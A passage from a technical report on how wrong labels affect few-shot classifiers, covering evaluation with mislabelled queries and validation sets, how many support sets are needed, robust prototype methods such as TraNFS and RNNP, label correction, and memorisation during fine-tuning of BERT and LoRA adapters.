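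Food101N gives only one result for each number of examples, and it has no clean version of the same training images to compare against. Relabelled datasets allow this comparison. The RVL-CDIP documents and the human labels for CIFAR-10, both discussed earlier, come with an original and a corrected label for each item. An experimenter could draw support sets from them twice, once with each set of labels, and directly measure the drop in accuracy from natural errors. The experimenter could not set the error rate freely, but could vary it somewhat by choosing classes with more or fewer mistakes.

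### Wrong labels among the queries

Steps 1 and 5 assume that the queries' labels are correct. Suppose instead that a test set with two classes has wrong labels at rate e, and that these errors are unrelated to the predictor's mistakes. A prediction agrees with the label if both are right or both are wrong, so a true accuracy a appears as

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

At e = 10%, a true accuracy of 90% appears as 82%, and 80% appears as 74%, so a real drop of 10 points appears as a drop of 8. The drop is multiplied by 1 − 2e, the same factor by which symmetric errors shrink the gap between class averages. If e is known, the true accuracy is a = (observed − e)/(1 − 2e).

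This correction depends heavily on the label errors being unrelated to the predictor's mistakes. A true accuracy of 90% would be measured as 100% if the wrong test labels all fell on items the predictor also gets wrong, and as 80% if they all fell on items it gets right. Likewise, 80% could be measured as anything from 70% to 90%, so a true drop of 10 points could look like a drop of 30 or a gain of 10. Wrong labels can realistically hide mistakes, because a predictor trained on labels that confuse letters with memos will agree with test labels that contain the same confusion.

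*Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) evaluated models with 40% of the evaluation labels wrong. Both the measured accuracies and the ranking of the models depended on whether the errors were symmetric or concentrated on particular inputs. Rechecking 10% of the labels, starting with the most suspicious, reduced the bias in choosing a model. A few-shot study may need only a few hundred queries, so checking all of their labels by hand is often practical.

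### Choosing settings with mislabelled data

Most predictors have settings, such as the strength of a penalty or the length of training, and the choice of setting can matter as much as the choice of method. Li and colleagues examined LogitClip, which limits the size of a model's output scores. Its best threshold was about 0.1 on a set of textures with 40% symmetric errors and above 1 on pet breeds with 40% paired errors, and a poor threshold could lower accuracy by more than 15%. Comparing such a method at one fixed setting is therefore weak evidence of how well it works.

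Developers usually have to choose between classifiers using held-out validation data that contains wrong labels. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) defend this practice in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*. They assume that the errors depend only on an item's true class, that the right label remains the most common one in every class, and that a perfect classifier is among the candidates. They prove that, under these conditions, the classifier with the highest accuracy on the mislabelled data is the perfect one, and that a classifier whose accuracy approaches that maximum becomes close to perfect.

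The theorem is less useful for choosing between two mediocre classifiers. Suppose two classes are equally common, and 40% of the first class's labels are wrong while all of the second's are right. A classifier that gets every item of the first class and 80% of the second right has a true accuracy of 90% but scores 70% on these labels. One that gets 60% and 95% right has a true accuracy of 77.5% but scores 73.5%. Validation would pick the worse classifier, however large the validation set. This reversal cannot happen with symmetric errors, because measured accuracy then rises with true accuracy.

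The other difficulty is that a score on few examples is imprecise. According to Chen and colleagues, with probability at least 1 − δ, the score on n mislabelled examples exceeds the accuracy on the whole mislabelled population by no more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). At δ = 1%, this bound is 4.8 points for 1,000 examples, which they consider a small validation set, and 30 points for 25 examples, the entire support set of a 5-way 5-shot task.

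Experiments on larger datasets also point to small samples as the problem. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (2022) trained several networks on CIFAR-10 with half of the labels wrong. Accuracy on a small mislabelled validation set barely correlated with accuracy on correct test labels. The validation set had to be around ten times as large to match the paper's own measure, which needs no labels.

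Using the test queries to choose when to stop training can make a network that memorises wrong labels late in training look much more robust than it is. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) therefore reports three numbers: the best test accuracy at any point in training, the average over the last few passes through the data, and the test accuracy at the point where a mislabelled validation set gave the highest score. Only the third imitates how a user could choose when to stop. If the first is much higher than the third, the method can do well, but a user would not know when to stop training.

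*FLEX* (2021), a benchmark for few-shot language tasks, provides no validation data for its test tasks, so developers choose settings on separate tasks and then keep them fixed. This also works for label errors if the separate tasks contain a range of error rates. Liang and colleagues found that training their method at a single error rate helped at that rate but carried over poorly to others, so testing a method at an error rate it has already seen can make it look more robust than it is.

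### How many support sets are enough

Accuracy varies from one support set to the next, and random label errors add to the variation. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, studied repeated runs of software-writing agents, but their formula for the number of runs applies to any average. To detect a true difference Δ between two methods, each method needs

n = 2 · ((z₁ + z₂) · σ/Δ)²

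runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. The constant z₁ is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. If accuracy varies by 5 points between support sets, detecting a 2-point difference takes 2 · (2.8 · 5/2)² = 98 sets per method.

Testing both methods on the same support sets, with the same wrong labels, removes most of this variation, because a set that is hard for one method tends to be hard for the other. The number of sets needed is then ((z₁ + z₂) · σ_d/Δ)², where σ_d is the standard deviation of the difference between the methods. If σ_d is 3 points, 18 sets are enough, or about 20 with a small-sample correction.

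A σ_d of 3 may be too low, because it requires a correlation of 0.82 between the two methods' accuracies. Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024) measured a correlation of 0.675 for one pair of methods on images of traffic signs in *Oops, I Sampled it Again*, which would make σ_d about 4.

| Difference to detect | Separate sets, σ = 5 | Shared sets, correlation 0.675 | Shared sets, σ_d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
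| 1 point | 392 | 128 | 71 |
| 2 points | 98 | 32 | 18 |
| 5 points | 16 | 6 | 3 |

(The smallest entries are too low, because the formula assumes a large sample.)

Comparing how much two methods lose to label errors is harder still, because it involves four averages instead of two. If each average uses separate support sets, detecting a 2-point difference between the two drops takes 196 sets per average. Using the same support sets with correct and corrupted labels reduces the number needed here too.

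In small tasks, σ is often larger than 5. Liang and colleagues report a 95% interval of ±0.16 points over 10,000 episodes for the prototype classifier with correct labels, which implies a standard deviation of 8.2 points between episodes. With 40% symmetric errors, the standard deviation is 9.7 points. Detecting a 2-point difference takes about 260 separate sets with the first standard deviation and 370 with the second. A number of sets chosen from a pilot run on correct labels would therefore be too small for labels with errors.

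Part of this spread comes from the queries, since 75 queries per episode measure accuracy only to within about 5 points. *Tiny models from tiny data* (2024) treats each query as a coin toss with the episode's own success rate. The variance of the estimate is then the variance between episodes plus a term that shrinks with the number of queries, all divided by the number of episodes. In mini-ImageNet, scoring on all 595 remaining images of each class would reduce the spread from 8.2 to about 6 points, so the same precision would take over 40% fewer episodes. When a method retrains a network for every support set, extra queries add almost no compute compared with the retraining. *Tiny models from tiny data* uses 120 episodes. In a simulation in *FLEX*, confidence intervals became reliable above about 60 episodes, and the benchmark uses 90, with about 470 test examples each.

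Prompt-tuning studies rarely come close to this many runs. Niu and Xue average three, and Wu and colleagues average four. With three separate training sets per method, the smallest difference that would be detected 80% of the time is about 2.3 times the standard deviation between sets, so a lead of 0.4 points on Food101N is weak evidence unless that deviation is very small.

Another problem with running thousands of episodes is that they reuse the same items. Liang and colleagues' 10,000 episodes on mini-ImageNet draw a million images from a pool of 12,000, so each image appears about 80 times. Their interval of ±0.16 measures how much the result would change with new episodes from those 12,000 images, not with new images. Lafargue and colleagues measured the difference on 840 texture images, where a logistic regression on CLIP features had an interval of ±0.5 points with reuse and ±4.5 without.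 Without reuse, queries use up the pool, so fewer queries per episode can be better. They found that about five per class was best for 5-shot tasks, instead of the customary 15.

Fewer comparisons give a clear winner without reuse, but testing both methods on the same episodes recovers much of this loss. Lafargue and colleagues made 135 comparisons without reuse. They found a clear winner in 57 when they compared separate averages and in 94 when they compared the methods episode by episode. In one case, the method that was significantly better under the customary procedure was significantly worse in the episode-by-episode comparison.

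### What to state in a report

Readers can judge a measurement of sensitivity to label error if its authors state:

- where the trusted labels came from, and who checked the queries;
- the error pattern, and whether the number of wrong labels was random, fixed for the whole support set or fixed per class, with any excluded draws;
- the error rate counted in the corrupted labels, as well as the intended one;
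- accuracy at every error rate, including zero, for the method and for an oracle built on the same predictor;
- which data, with which labels, decided the settings and the length of training, and whether the method knew the error rate;
- the number of support sets, the standard deviation between them, and whether the methods shared them;
- whether items recur across episodes;
- any result on naturally occurring errors.

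## How fast do few-shot classifiers fail, and does robust averaging help?

Studies of wrong labels in few-shot tasks commonly compare their results with the 2022 benchmark by Liang and colleagues, which uses 5-way 5-shot tasks from mini-ImageNet with images of 84 by 84 pixels. A network of four convolutional layers, trained on 64 classes, turns each image into a feature vector, and the test tasks come from 20 other classes. Liang and colleagues chose such a small network to emphasise the classifier over the features, so the accuracies below are low by current standards. Each accuracy is an average over 10,000 episodes with symmetric label errors.

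| Error rate | Mean prototypes | Oracle | Points lost to having fewer correct examples | Points lost to the wrong labels themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.3% | 68.2% | – | – |
| 20% | 62.4% | 66.1% | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| 40% | 51.4% | 62.6% | 5.7 | 11.2 |
| 60% | 38.3% | 56.9% | 11.4 | 18.6 |

At each label error rate, the wrong labels themselves cause a little under two thirds of the drop in accuracy. Random guessing would be 20% accurate, so when 60% of the labels are wrong, the prototype classifier keeps well under half of its advantage over guessing.

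Other standard classifiers did no better. With 40% of the labels wrong, a linear classifier on the same features reached 47.2% accuracy, a single nearest neighbour 38.7%, and MAML, which trains a network to adapt to a new task in a few steps, 42.6%. With three examples per class, one wrong label in each class lowered the accuracy of mean prototypes from 62.5% to 48.8%. Dropping the mislabelled example from each class would have given 56.9%.

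### Why paired errors hurt more and outliers less

When 40% of the examples were wrong, mean prototypes scored 47.8% with paired errors, 51.4% with symmetric errors and 57.1% with outliers. The scores differ because each type of error pulls the prototypes to a different place.

Suppose that all class averages are equally far apart and that each prototype is a mixture of the averages of the classes its five images actually show. For a query at its class's average, the correct prototype's lead over a rival is proportional to the query class's share of the correct prototype minus its share of the rival.

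- With correct labels, the lead is 1 − 0 = 1.
- With two outliers per class that resemble none of the five classes, it is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6. The outliers dilute the prototype but do not move it towards a rival.
- With two symmetric errors from different classes, it is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 against any rival that contains one of the class's images.
- With two paired errors it is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, because both of the rival's wrong images come from the same class.

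The measured accuracies fall in the same order. Three outliers per class (47.0%) cost about as much as two paired errors.

### Medians and weighted averages

A natural remedy is to replace the mean with an average that is harder to pull away. The mean minimises the sum of squared distances to the examples, so a distant example has a large influence. The spatial median minimises the sum of plain distances. Liang and colleagues compute it with a slightly smoothed distance,

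L(p) = Σ (√(‖p − h_i‖² + ε²) − ε),

where the h_i are the feature vectors of a class's examples and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. No formula gives the minimum directly, so they approach it step by step. In the simplified version of their update, each step replaces p with a weighted average of the examples, and an example's weight is inversely proportional to its distance from the current p.

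Statisticians measure the robustness of an average by its breakdown point, the smallest share of the examples that can move it arbitrarily far. One bad example is enough to do this to the mean. The spatial median has a breakdown point of one half, so two bad examples out of five cannot move it arbitrarily far. If the three correct examples all sit at one point, the median stays there. Moving it a distance t away would add 3t to its total distance from the correct examples and reduce its total distance from the two wrong ones by at most 2t, and the median minimizes the sum of the two totals.

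Real feature vectors are much more scattered, so the guarantee helps little. In the earlier ridge regression example, the class accounts for a fifth of an item's squared length and variation specific to the item accounts for the rest. With such features, if a class has three correct examples and two from another class, the wrong examples make up 40% of the mean and 36% of the spatial median. The median reduces their share only slightly because all five examples lie at similar distances from the centre. The breakdown point describes protection against extreme points, and a mislabelled image is seldom one, since it is an ordinary image of another class.

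The other simple remedy gives each example a weight according to how well it agrees with the others that share its label. With cosine similarity, the score of example i is its average similarity to the other K − 1 examples,

a_i = (1/(K − 1)) · Σ_{j≠i} cos(h_i, h_j),

and a softmax turns the scores into weights,

w_i = exp(a_i/T) / Σ_j exp(a_j/T).

The prototype is the sum of the w_i·h_i. Liang and colleagues also tried negative distances as scores. The temperature T controls how much the weights differ. As T grows, the prototype approaches the mean, and as T approaches zero, it approaches the single example closest to the rest.

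Suppose images of the same class have a similarity of 0.5, images of different classes have a similarity of 0.3, and T is 0.2, as in the benchmark. If a class has two wrong examples from two different classes, their combined weight falls from 40% to 29%. If both come from the same class, it falls only to 34%, because their similarity to each other raises their weight.

| Accuracy on mini-ImageNet | Symmetric 20% | Symmetric 40% | Symmetric 60% | Paired 40% | Outliers 40% |
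|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 62.4% | 51.4% | 38.3% | 47.8% | 57.1% |
| Spatial median | 63.2% | 51.9% | 39.3% | 48.8% | 57.9% |
| Cosine weights | 63.5% | 52.4% | 39.9% | 49.4% | 58.4% |
| TraNFS (described below) | 65.1% | 56.7% | 42.6% | 54.0% | 59.0% |
| Oracle | 66.1% | 62.6% | 56.9% | 62.6% | 62.6% |

The simple remedies raise accuracy by about a point and barely reduce it when all labels are correct, so they are reasonable defaults. But at 40% symmetric label errors, even cosine weights close only 9% of the gap to the oracle.

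A lower temperature can recover more accuracy. With squared distances and T = 5, accuracy at 40% symmetric errors rose to 53.8%, 2.4 points above the mean, while accuracy with correct labels fell by 0.7 points. But the best temperature depends on the number of examples. At 40% errors, absolute distances with T = 10 were 0.7 points better than the mean with five examples per class and 4.6 points worse with ten. The right value would be hard to find with a single small support set.

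### A transformer that learns which examples to discount

Liang and colleagues also trained a model, TraNFS, to build the prototypes. It is a small transformer, the kind of network that underlies language models, with two or three layers. Its input consists of the 25 support images' feature vectors, each marked with a learned vector for its assigned class, and five extra positions, one per class. In every layer, each position collects information from all the others in proportion to learned attention weights, and the outputs at the five extra positions become the prototypes. Each query still gets the class of its nearest prototype, so the transformer runs only once per support set.

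Attention maps suggest how the model works. The first layer mostly combines the examples of each class, much as a mean would, and later layers reduce the attention on examples that don't fit their class. The maps cover only a few selected cases, but one-layer versions of the model did no better than the mean, which is consistent with this account.

Training minimises a sum of three losses:

- The query loss is the usual few-shot loss, which rewards prototypes that lie closer to the queries of their own class than the other prototypes do.
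- The clean-prototype loss is the squared distance between each predicted prototype and the mean of the class's correctly labelled examples. It has a weight of 5.
- The error-detection loss trains a small classifier to recognise which support examples are mislabelled. It has a weight of 0.5.

The clean-prototype loss is the more important of the two additions. Removing it lowered accuracy from 56.7% to 53.1% with 40% symmetric label errors, and from 68.5% to 63.8% with correct labels. Removing the error-detection loss lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points with 40% errors.

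TraNFS also needs wrong labels during training. A version trained only on correct labels reached 52.9% at 40% errors, little better than cosine weights, presumably because averaging is enough when all labels are correct. Training on a mixture of episodes with 0%, 20% and 40% errors raised this to 56.7%. Training only on episodes with 60% errors lowered accuracy on correct labels to 50.4%. Training with wrong labels did not help mean prototypes, which have no adjustable part that could learn to give an example less weight.

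At 40% symmetric errors, TraNFS beats the mean by 5.2 points and closes 47% of the gap to the oracle. It closes 73% of the gap at 20% errors and only 23% at 60%. With ten examples per class and 40% errors, TraNFS still beats the mean by 5.1 points (64.6% against 59.5%), while the spatial median beats the mean by 0.4 points.

Both added losses require knowing which training labels are wrong, so the developer needs a large collection of related classes with trustworthy labels. Liang and colleagues name this as a limitation. It is mild for everyday photographs but serious for, say, a new kind of medical scan.

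### The correct class must be the largest group

All these remedies look for examples that agree with each other and treat the rest as suspect. They assume that the correct class is the largest group among the examples with a given label. If three of five images labelled "wolf" show the same breed of dog, the median, the weights and the transformer will all favour that breed, since nothing in the support set shows that those three labels are wrong.

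The benchmark excludes draws in which the correct class is not the sole largest group among a class's examples, but real label errors can produce such draws. If each label is wrong independently with probability 40%, and the errors are symmetric, this happens in 23% of classes with five examples. In a 5-way task, it affects at least one class 73% of the time. The gains in the table are therefore probably larger than a user with random errors at that rate would see. At a 20% error rate, such draws are far less common.

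### Clustering the support set

RNNP, the method by Mazumder and colleagues, uses the whole support set to correct each prototype. An image of class B that carries the label A should lie closer to the other B images than to the A images. RNNP therefore starts from the mean prototypes and runs three rounds of soft k-means. Each round gives every feature vector a weight in each class based on its distance from the current prototypes, then moves each prototype to the weighted average of all the vectors. To have more points to cluster, RNNP also creates artificial ones by mixing 80% of one example with 20% of another that has the same label. It treats these as unlabelled because either example may be mislabelled.

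With 40% of the labels wrong, RNNP raised the accuracy of mean prototypes from 64.6% to 69.0% on features from ResNet-12, a 12-layer network. It raised accuracy from 65.1% to 71.0% when the prototypes came from FEAT, a method that pushes prototypes apart. Mazumder and colleagues reported the best of five runs, but each run had 1,000 episodes, so this inflates a result by only about a third of a percentage point, and it inflates the comparison method's results equally.

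In the benchmark by Liang and colleagues, however, RNNP barely beat the mean, reaching 51.6% against 51.4% with five examples per class and 60.5% against 59.5% with ten. This is probably because the features were weaker. Clustering can find the true groups only if they are separate, and a four-layer network separates unfamiliar classes poorly.

Mazumder and colleagues used the same episodes to test Co-Teaching+ and JoCoR, the two methods for large datasets that, as described earlier, scored below the unprotected classifier. Both methods train two networks. In Co-Teaching+, the networks select low-loss examples for each other from those on which they disagree. JoCoR trains the networks to agree and keeps the examples with the lowest combined loss. In each episode, both networks learn from the same 25 images. A ResNet-12 can memorise these almost at once, and after that the wrongly labelled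 images have low losses too. The two networks also start as copies of the same pretrained network, so they probably make similar mistakes and can't correct each other well.

### Do stronger pretrained features narrow the gap?

*RoNFA* (Xiang, Xing and Jin, 2025) repeats the benchmark's error types with a vision transformer, a much larger pretrained network, whose parameters stay fixed. Its method also begins with soft k-means from the mean prototypes and continues until the centres settle. A "neural field" modelled on receptive fields in the brain then classifies the queries. Each class responds to queries within a certain radius of its centre, and the method adjusts this shared radius until exactly one class responds. That class must have the nearest centre, so the improvement over mean prototypes comes from the clustering.

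With 60% symmetric errors on mini-ImageNet, mean prototypes scored 88.3% and the neural-field method 98.3%. With 40% paired errors, the scores were 91.1% and 98.8%. RNNP, which also relies on clustering, did worse than mean prototypes in both cases, at 77.3% and 88.0%. This may be due to its artificial points, its three rounds or the way Xiang and colleagues implemented it, but clustering isn't necessarily safe at high error rates. The reported confidence intervals, some as small as ±0.01 points, are too narrow for 600 test tasks, so differences of a few tenths of a point deserve little weight.

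For plain mean prototypes, results from several networks show what better features do:

| Features and test images | All labels correct | 40% symmetric errors | Drop in points | Growth in mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers, mini-ImageNet (Liang and colleagues) | 68.3% | 51.4% | 16.9 | × 1.5 |
| ResNet-12, mini-ImageNet (Mazumder and colleagues) | 80.5% | 64.6% | 15.9 | × 1.8 |
| Vision transformer, tiered-ImageNet (Xiang and colleagues) | 94.7% | 89.4% | 5.3 | × 2.0 |
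| Vision transformer, mini-ImageNet (Xiang and colleagues) | 98.5% | 96.4% | 2.1 | × 2.3 |

Stronger features greatly narrow the accuracy gap in percentage points. When classes lie far apart, a prototype can move a long way before a typical query is assigned to a different class. But wrong labels multiply the number of mistakes by a larger factor when the features are better, and the gap widens again under harder conditions. On tiered-ImageNet, the vision transformer's mean prototypes lost 12.3 points of accuracy with 40% paired errors and 19.9 points with 60% symmetric errors.

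The vision transformer's results may also be too optimistic. Xiang and colleagues don't say which images it was trained on. If these included ImageNet's classes, the network had already been trained on the test classes. Higher accuracy on correct labels also does not guarantee robustness to wrong ones. Liang and colleagues tried features from another training method, NegMargin, with its own classifier. It scored 69.7% on correct labels, compared with 68.3% for mean prototypes, but with 40% of labels wrong it scored 47.5%, compared with 51.4% for mean prototypes.

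Evidence from more varied images is less encouraging. In *Reliable Few-shot Learning under Dual Noises*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) tested six pretrained models, including CLIP, on ten image collections that include fungi, traffic signs and sketches. Each class had ten examples. The "dual noises" are cluttered images and images from unknown classes, either of which can occur in the support set or among the queries. Images from unknown classes in the support set are what this report calls outlier errors. No labels were swapped. With 30% outliers, average accuracy fell from 78.0% to 67.6%. DeiT, the strongest model on correct labels, lost 7 points, and CLIP lost 10.

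These models had learned from far more data than the four-layer network, yet they lost about as much. Unlike the model in Xiang and colleagues' test, all six adapted to the support set, either by updating their own parameters or by training small added modules. Such training can fit the wrong labels. *Towards Robust Adaptation of Graph Foundation Models under Label Noise* (2026) found that full fine-tuning of a pretrained graph model did so within the first few passes through the data. The images were also more varied than those Xiang and colleagues used, so the evidence can't show how much of the loss comes from adaptation.

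Zhang, Song and colleagues' remedy, DETA++, extends their 2023 method DETA. It crops random regions from every support image and compares each region with regions from other images. A region gets a high weight if it resembles images with the same label more than images with other labels. The method averages the region weights for each image and leaves images below a threshold out of the prototype. An additional loss pushes the model towards uncertain predictions on low-weight regions. To classify queries, the method keeps the best regions of each class and averages them.

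With 30% outliers, DETA++ raised average accuracy from 67.6% to 72.1%, and the older DETA reached 70.9%. Most of this improvement also appears without outliers, where DETA++ raised accuracy from 78.0% to 81.7%, probably because it ignores cluttered backgrounds. The outliers lowered accuracy by 10.4 points without DETA++ and by 9.6 points with it. DETA++ is thus a better few-shot method overall but only slightly less sensitive to this kind of label error.

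On the query side, the model must detect items that belong to none of the classes. Zhang, Song and colleagues measured the share of these items that a model accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of the items that do belong. Adding DETA++ to a prompt-tuned CLIP cut this rate by 8.6% on ImageNet. A closed-set classifier cannot reject an item, so its accuracy does not measure this ability.

### Correcting labels instead of discarding examples

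The oracle only drops wrong examples, so a method that corrects their labels can beat it. The clearest case comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Self-Denoising Model for Robust Few-Shot Relation Extraction*. In relation extraction, a model reads a sentence with two marked entities and names the relation between them. They used FewRel, a collection of Wikipedia sentences with 100 relations, with symmetric errors, and extracted features with BERT, an older language model.

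| 5-way 5-shot accuracy on FewRel | 0% errors | 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean prototypes | 91.3% | 87.3% | 82.2% | 70.7% |
| Oracle that drops wrong examples | 91.3% | 88.9% | 87.7% | 80.9% |
| TraNFS, retrained for this task | 93.9% | 90.9% | 89.1% | 79.9% |
| Label correction | 96.7% | 96.3% | 95.4% | 91.2% |

The label-correcting model lost 1.3 points at 40% errors, less than the 3.6 points the oracle lost from having fewer examples. Its first stage gives each example a weight that falls with its distance to the nearest example with the same label, because a mislabelled sentence tends to be far from the others with its label. The weighted examples form prototypes, every example takes the label of its nearest prototype, and the process repeats. In the second stage, each example adds its neighbours' labels to its own, in proportion to their similarity. At 60% errors, accuracy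 fell to 78.5% without the first stage and to 88.0% without the second.

Before this relabelling, a trained layer moves the examples of each relation closer together, because BERT's features separate the relations poorly (a silhouette score of 0.28, where 1 means perfect separation). Without this layer, accuracy with 60% of labels wrong was 87.8%. As in TraNFS, training uses artificially corrupted tasks from a large collection of correctly labelled relations, but the training reward is the accuracy that a classifier reaches on clean tasks after learning from the corrected labels.

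The comparison with the oracle isn't entirely fair because the label-correcting model starts 5.4 points higher on correct labels and treats a written description of each relation as a sixth example whose label is always right. Descriptions alone don't prevent wrong labels from lowering accuracy. SimpleFSRE, a prototype method that also uses them, fell from 94.1% to 84.8% at 40% errors. But they give label correction a reliable example to work from, which an image task with five photographs and no class names would lack.

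Two methods built on language models, one with ChatGPT and one with Llama 2, lost 10.8 and 9.3 points when 40% of the labels were wrong, about as much as mean prototypes. Both models are several generations old. A later section covers wrong examples in prompts in more detail.

Text can also help image classifiers tolerate wrong labels. *Memory-Modular Classification* (2025) built each class's prototype from the web images that best matched web text about that class. With 20% of the items mislabelled, these prototypes were as accurate as clean ones, to within the margin of error, while averages of randomly chosen images became less accurate as errors increased.

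## When does a pretrained model resist wrong labels during fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning changes the pretrained model itself, so wrong labels can damage its features as well as the classifier. The damage depends mainly on how long training runs and which parameters it updates. Most of the experiments used full training sets. The exceptions are some prompt-tuning tests, which used 16 examples per class, and the tests on graph models, which used 5 to 20.

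### The general pattern first, the exceptions later

Networks trained on large datasets usually fit correct labels before wrong ones, a finding that *ChronoSelect* (2025) traces to experiments by Arpit and others. Correct labels probably come first because those within a class push the parameters in similar directions, so their effects add up, while randomly wrong labels push in scattered directions and mostly cancel. Once the network fits the correct examples well, those examples have little further effect, and most of the remaining training signal comes from the wrong labels.

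Early stopping ends training between the two stages, and the gap between them can be long. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026), small networks took a median of 18 passes through the data to fit a correctly labelled training set perfectly, and 113 to 122 to fit a partly mislabelled one.

Knowing when to stop fine-tuning is the hard part. The same study tried stopping when a measure of the network's complexity peaked, which requires no labels. This worked at low error rates but failed at high ones, where stopping based on the score on a mislabelled validation set did better. But a 5-way 5-shot task has no examples to spare for a validation set.

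Stopping training early is not always worthwhile. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained language models on arithmetic and reasoning problems, some with wrong answers. Until about step 5,000, the arithmetic model gave the right answer even to problems whose training label was wrong. It then began to reproduce the wrong labels, but its accuracy on new problems was still near-perfect at the end of training.

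### When the order reverses or stops mattering

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found the opposite order in two-layer networks trained on about 6,400 sums modulo 113, which fitted the wrong answers slightly sooner than the correct ones. A three-layer network trained on MNIST did the same. Both experiments used full-batch training, in which every step uses all the examples at once. Liu and Lu explain that a mislabelled example can then have a stronger effect early in training than a correctly labelled one. Few-shot fine-tuning is often full-batch too, because a support set of 25 images normally fits into a single batch. Their networks started from random parameters, so a pretrained model may behave differently, but it would be unwise to assume that it will fit correct labels first when fine-tuned on 25 examples.

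Large networks may not need early stopping. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 7,000 images, 1,400 of which showed cars with random labels. Small or shallow networks got worse on new cats and dogs as they memorised the car labels. Larger, deeper convolutional networks reached their best accuracy after they had fitted all the car labels.

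Their theory covers a simpler learner, a kernel method, which predicts from similarities between items. Its similarity measure has one part that the learner uses for the shared rule and another that lets it store individual labels. Call the ratio of the storing part to the shared part b. If b is too small, the learner can store wrong labels only by distorting the rule, and it should stop early. Their formulas imply that the best value is

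b = (1 − a²)/a², with a = (1 − ε)·√(2/π),

where ε is the share of labels drawn at random. At this value, training to the end gives lower error than stopping at any earlier time or using any other b. If 10% of two-class labels are wrong (ε = 20%), the best b is about 1.5, and if 20% are wrong, it is about 3.4. The value doesn't depend on how many examples there are per input dimension. It does assume that both numbers are very large, and Boncoraglio and Zdeborová leave open how deep networks come to have a favourable ratio.

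### BERT ignored wrong labels and rare classes alike

The best-known early evidence that pretrained models resist label errors comes from BERT, a language model from 2018. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned it to find the names of people, places and organisations in news text (the CoNLL03 dataset), with up to half of the labels wrong. Training went through three phases:

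- In the fitting phase, accuracy rose quickly on training and validation data.
- In the settling phase, accuracy stayed level for several passes, and BERT ignored the wrong labels entirely.
- In the memorisation phase, BERT learned the wrong labels one by one, and validation accuracy fell.

With 30% of the labels wrong, validation performance in the settling phase was only 0.9% lower than with correct labels. The wrongly labelled examples also had such high training losses that simply clustering the losses identified them with an F1 score (which balances missed errors against false alarms) above 90%. Pretraining seems to produce the settling phase, since the same network had none when trained from random parameters. The phase may be specific to language models, though, because an image network pretrained on photographs began to memorise wrong labels at once.

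Tänzer and colleagues then tested a scarce class with correct labels by removing all but a fixed number of the sentences that mention a place. BERT needed about 25 of these sentences before it predicted the class at all, and about 100 before its performance levelled off. On a set of biomedical texts, it needed nearly 50 examples before it predicted the scarce class at all.

Both results probably have the same cause. BERT learned frequent patterns but not infrequent ones, and five correct examples of a rare class are as infrequent as five mistakes. A model that resists wrong labels when data is plentiful therefore may not do so when data is scarce. The test differed from a standard few-shot task because the rare class competed with thousands of examples of other classes, whereas a 5-way 5-shot set has no common class. Tänzer and colleagues got better results on rare classes by replacing BERT's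 classifier with prototypes.

### What low-rank updates can and cannot memorise

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is the most popular way to fine-tune only a small set of parameters. It keeps a pretrained d × k weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product BA to it, where B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r is small, often 4 to 16. With d = k = 768, W₀ has about 590,000 entries, but a rank-4 update can vary in only r(d + k − r) = 6,128 independent ways.

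Steele (2026), in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, builds a theory on this count. It has three parts.

**Capacity.** With more than r(d + k − r) training examples, there are label assignments that no rank-r update can fit. Correct labels follow a pattern that a low-rank update can usually express, so the assignments it cannot fit are mostly arbitrary. The proof assumes the outputs must match exactly, but a classifier only has to score the labeled class highest, so Steele treats the limit as a rough guide for classification.

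As the rank r increases, one part of the error, r^(−2α), shrinks and another, (1 + η)·r·d/n, grows. Here n is the number of examples, and α measures how well a low rank captures the task. The best rank is then proportional to (n/(d(1 + η)))^(1/(2α + 1)). This holds exactly only for squared loss.

The model starts to memorise wrong labels at a time proportional to (1/(γσ_r))·log(1/η), where γ is the learning rate, η is the error rate, and σ_r is the strength of the weakest pattern in the correct labels that a rank-r update can learn. Raising the error rate from 20% to 40% makes memorisation start about 43% earlier. The analysis assumes that the parameters stay close to their starting values.

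The capacity limit does not apply to few-shot tasks. Even at rank 1, it applies only above 1,535 examples for a single matrix of this size, and LoRA usually updates many matrices. The second result is more informative. With α = 1, going from no errors to 40% errors lowers the best rank by only about 11%, while cutting the number of examples a hundredfold lowers it by a factor of 4.6. By this theory, a small dataset is a much stronger reason for a low rank than a high error rate is. The timing formula, as written, conflicts with Steele's experiments. Because σ_r shrinks as the rank grows, the formula implies that higher ranks memorise later, but in the experiments they memorised earlier.

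Steele tested the theory on full datasets with symmetric errors. After 50 passes through AG News, a set of news items on four topics, adapters of rank 2 and 4 could not fit all the labels when many were wrong, while ranks 32 and 64 came close even at 40% errors. The best rank at 30% errors was about 8. Steele also trained two adapters, of rank 4 and 16, and flagged the labels that the larger one fitted much better. This method found the wrong labels with an F1 score of 91% on AG News and 80% on film reviews, but it did not make the classifier more accurate, scoring 91.5% on AG News, the same as ordinary training.

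### Does LoRA beat full fine-tuning?

Steele left the comparison between full fine-tuning and LoRA to future work. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compared them using GPT-2 to classify reviews as positive or negative, with 40% of the training labels flipped. Full fine-tuning reached 75.5% accuracy and LoRA 73.9%. The paper also cites earlier work that found LoRA and similar methods more robust at error rates of 20% to 60%, so the result varies with the model and task.

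| Sentiment accuracy after fine-tuning | Correct labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
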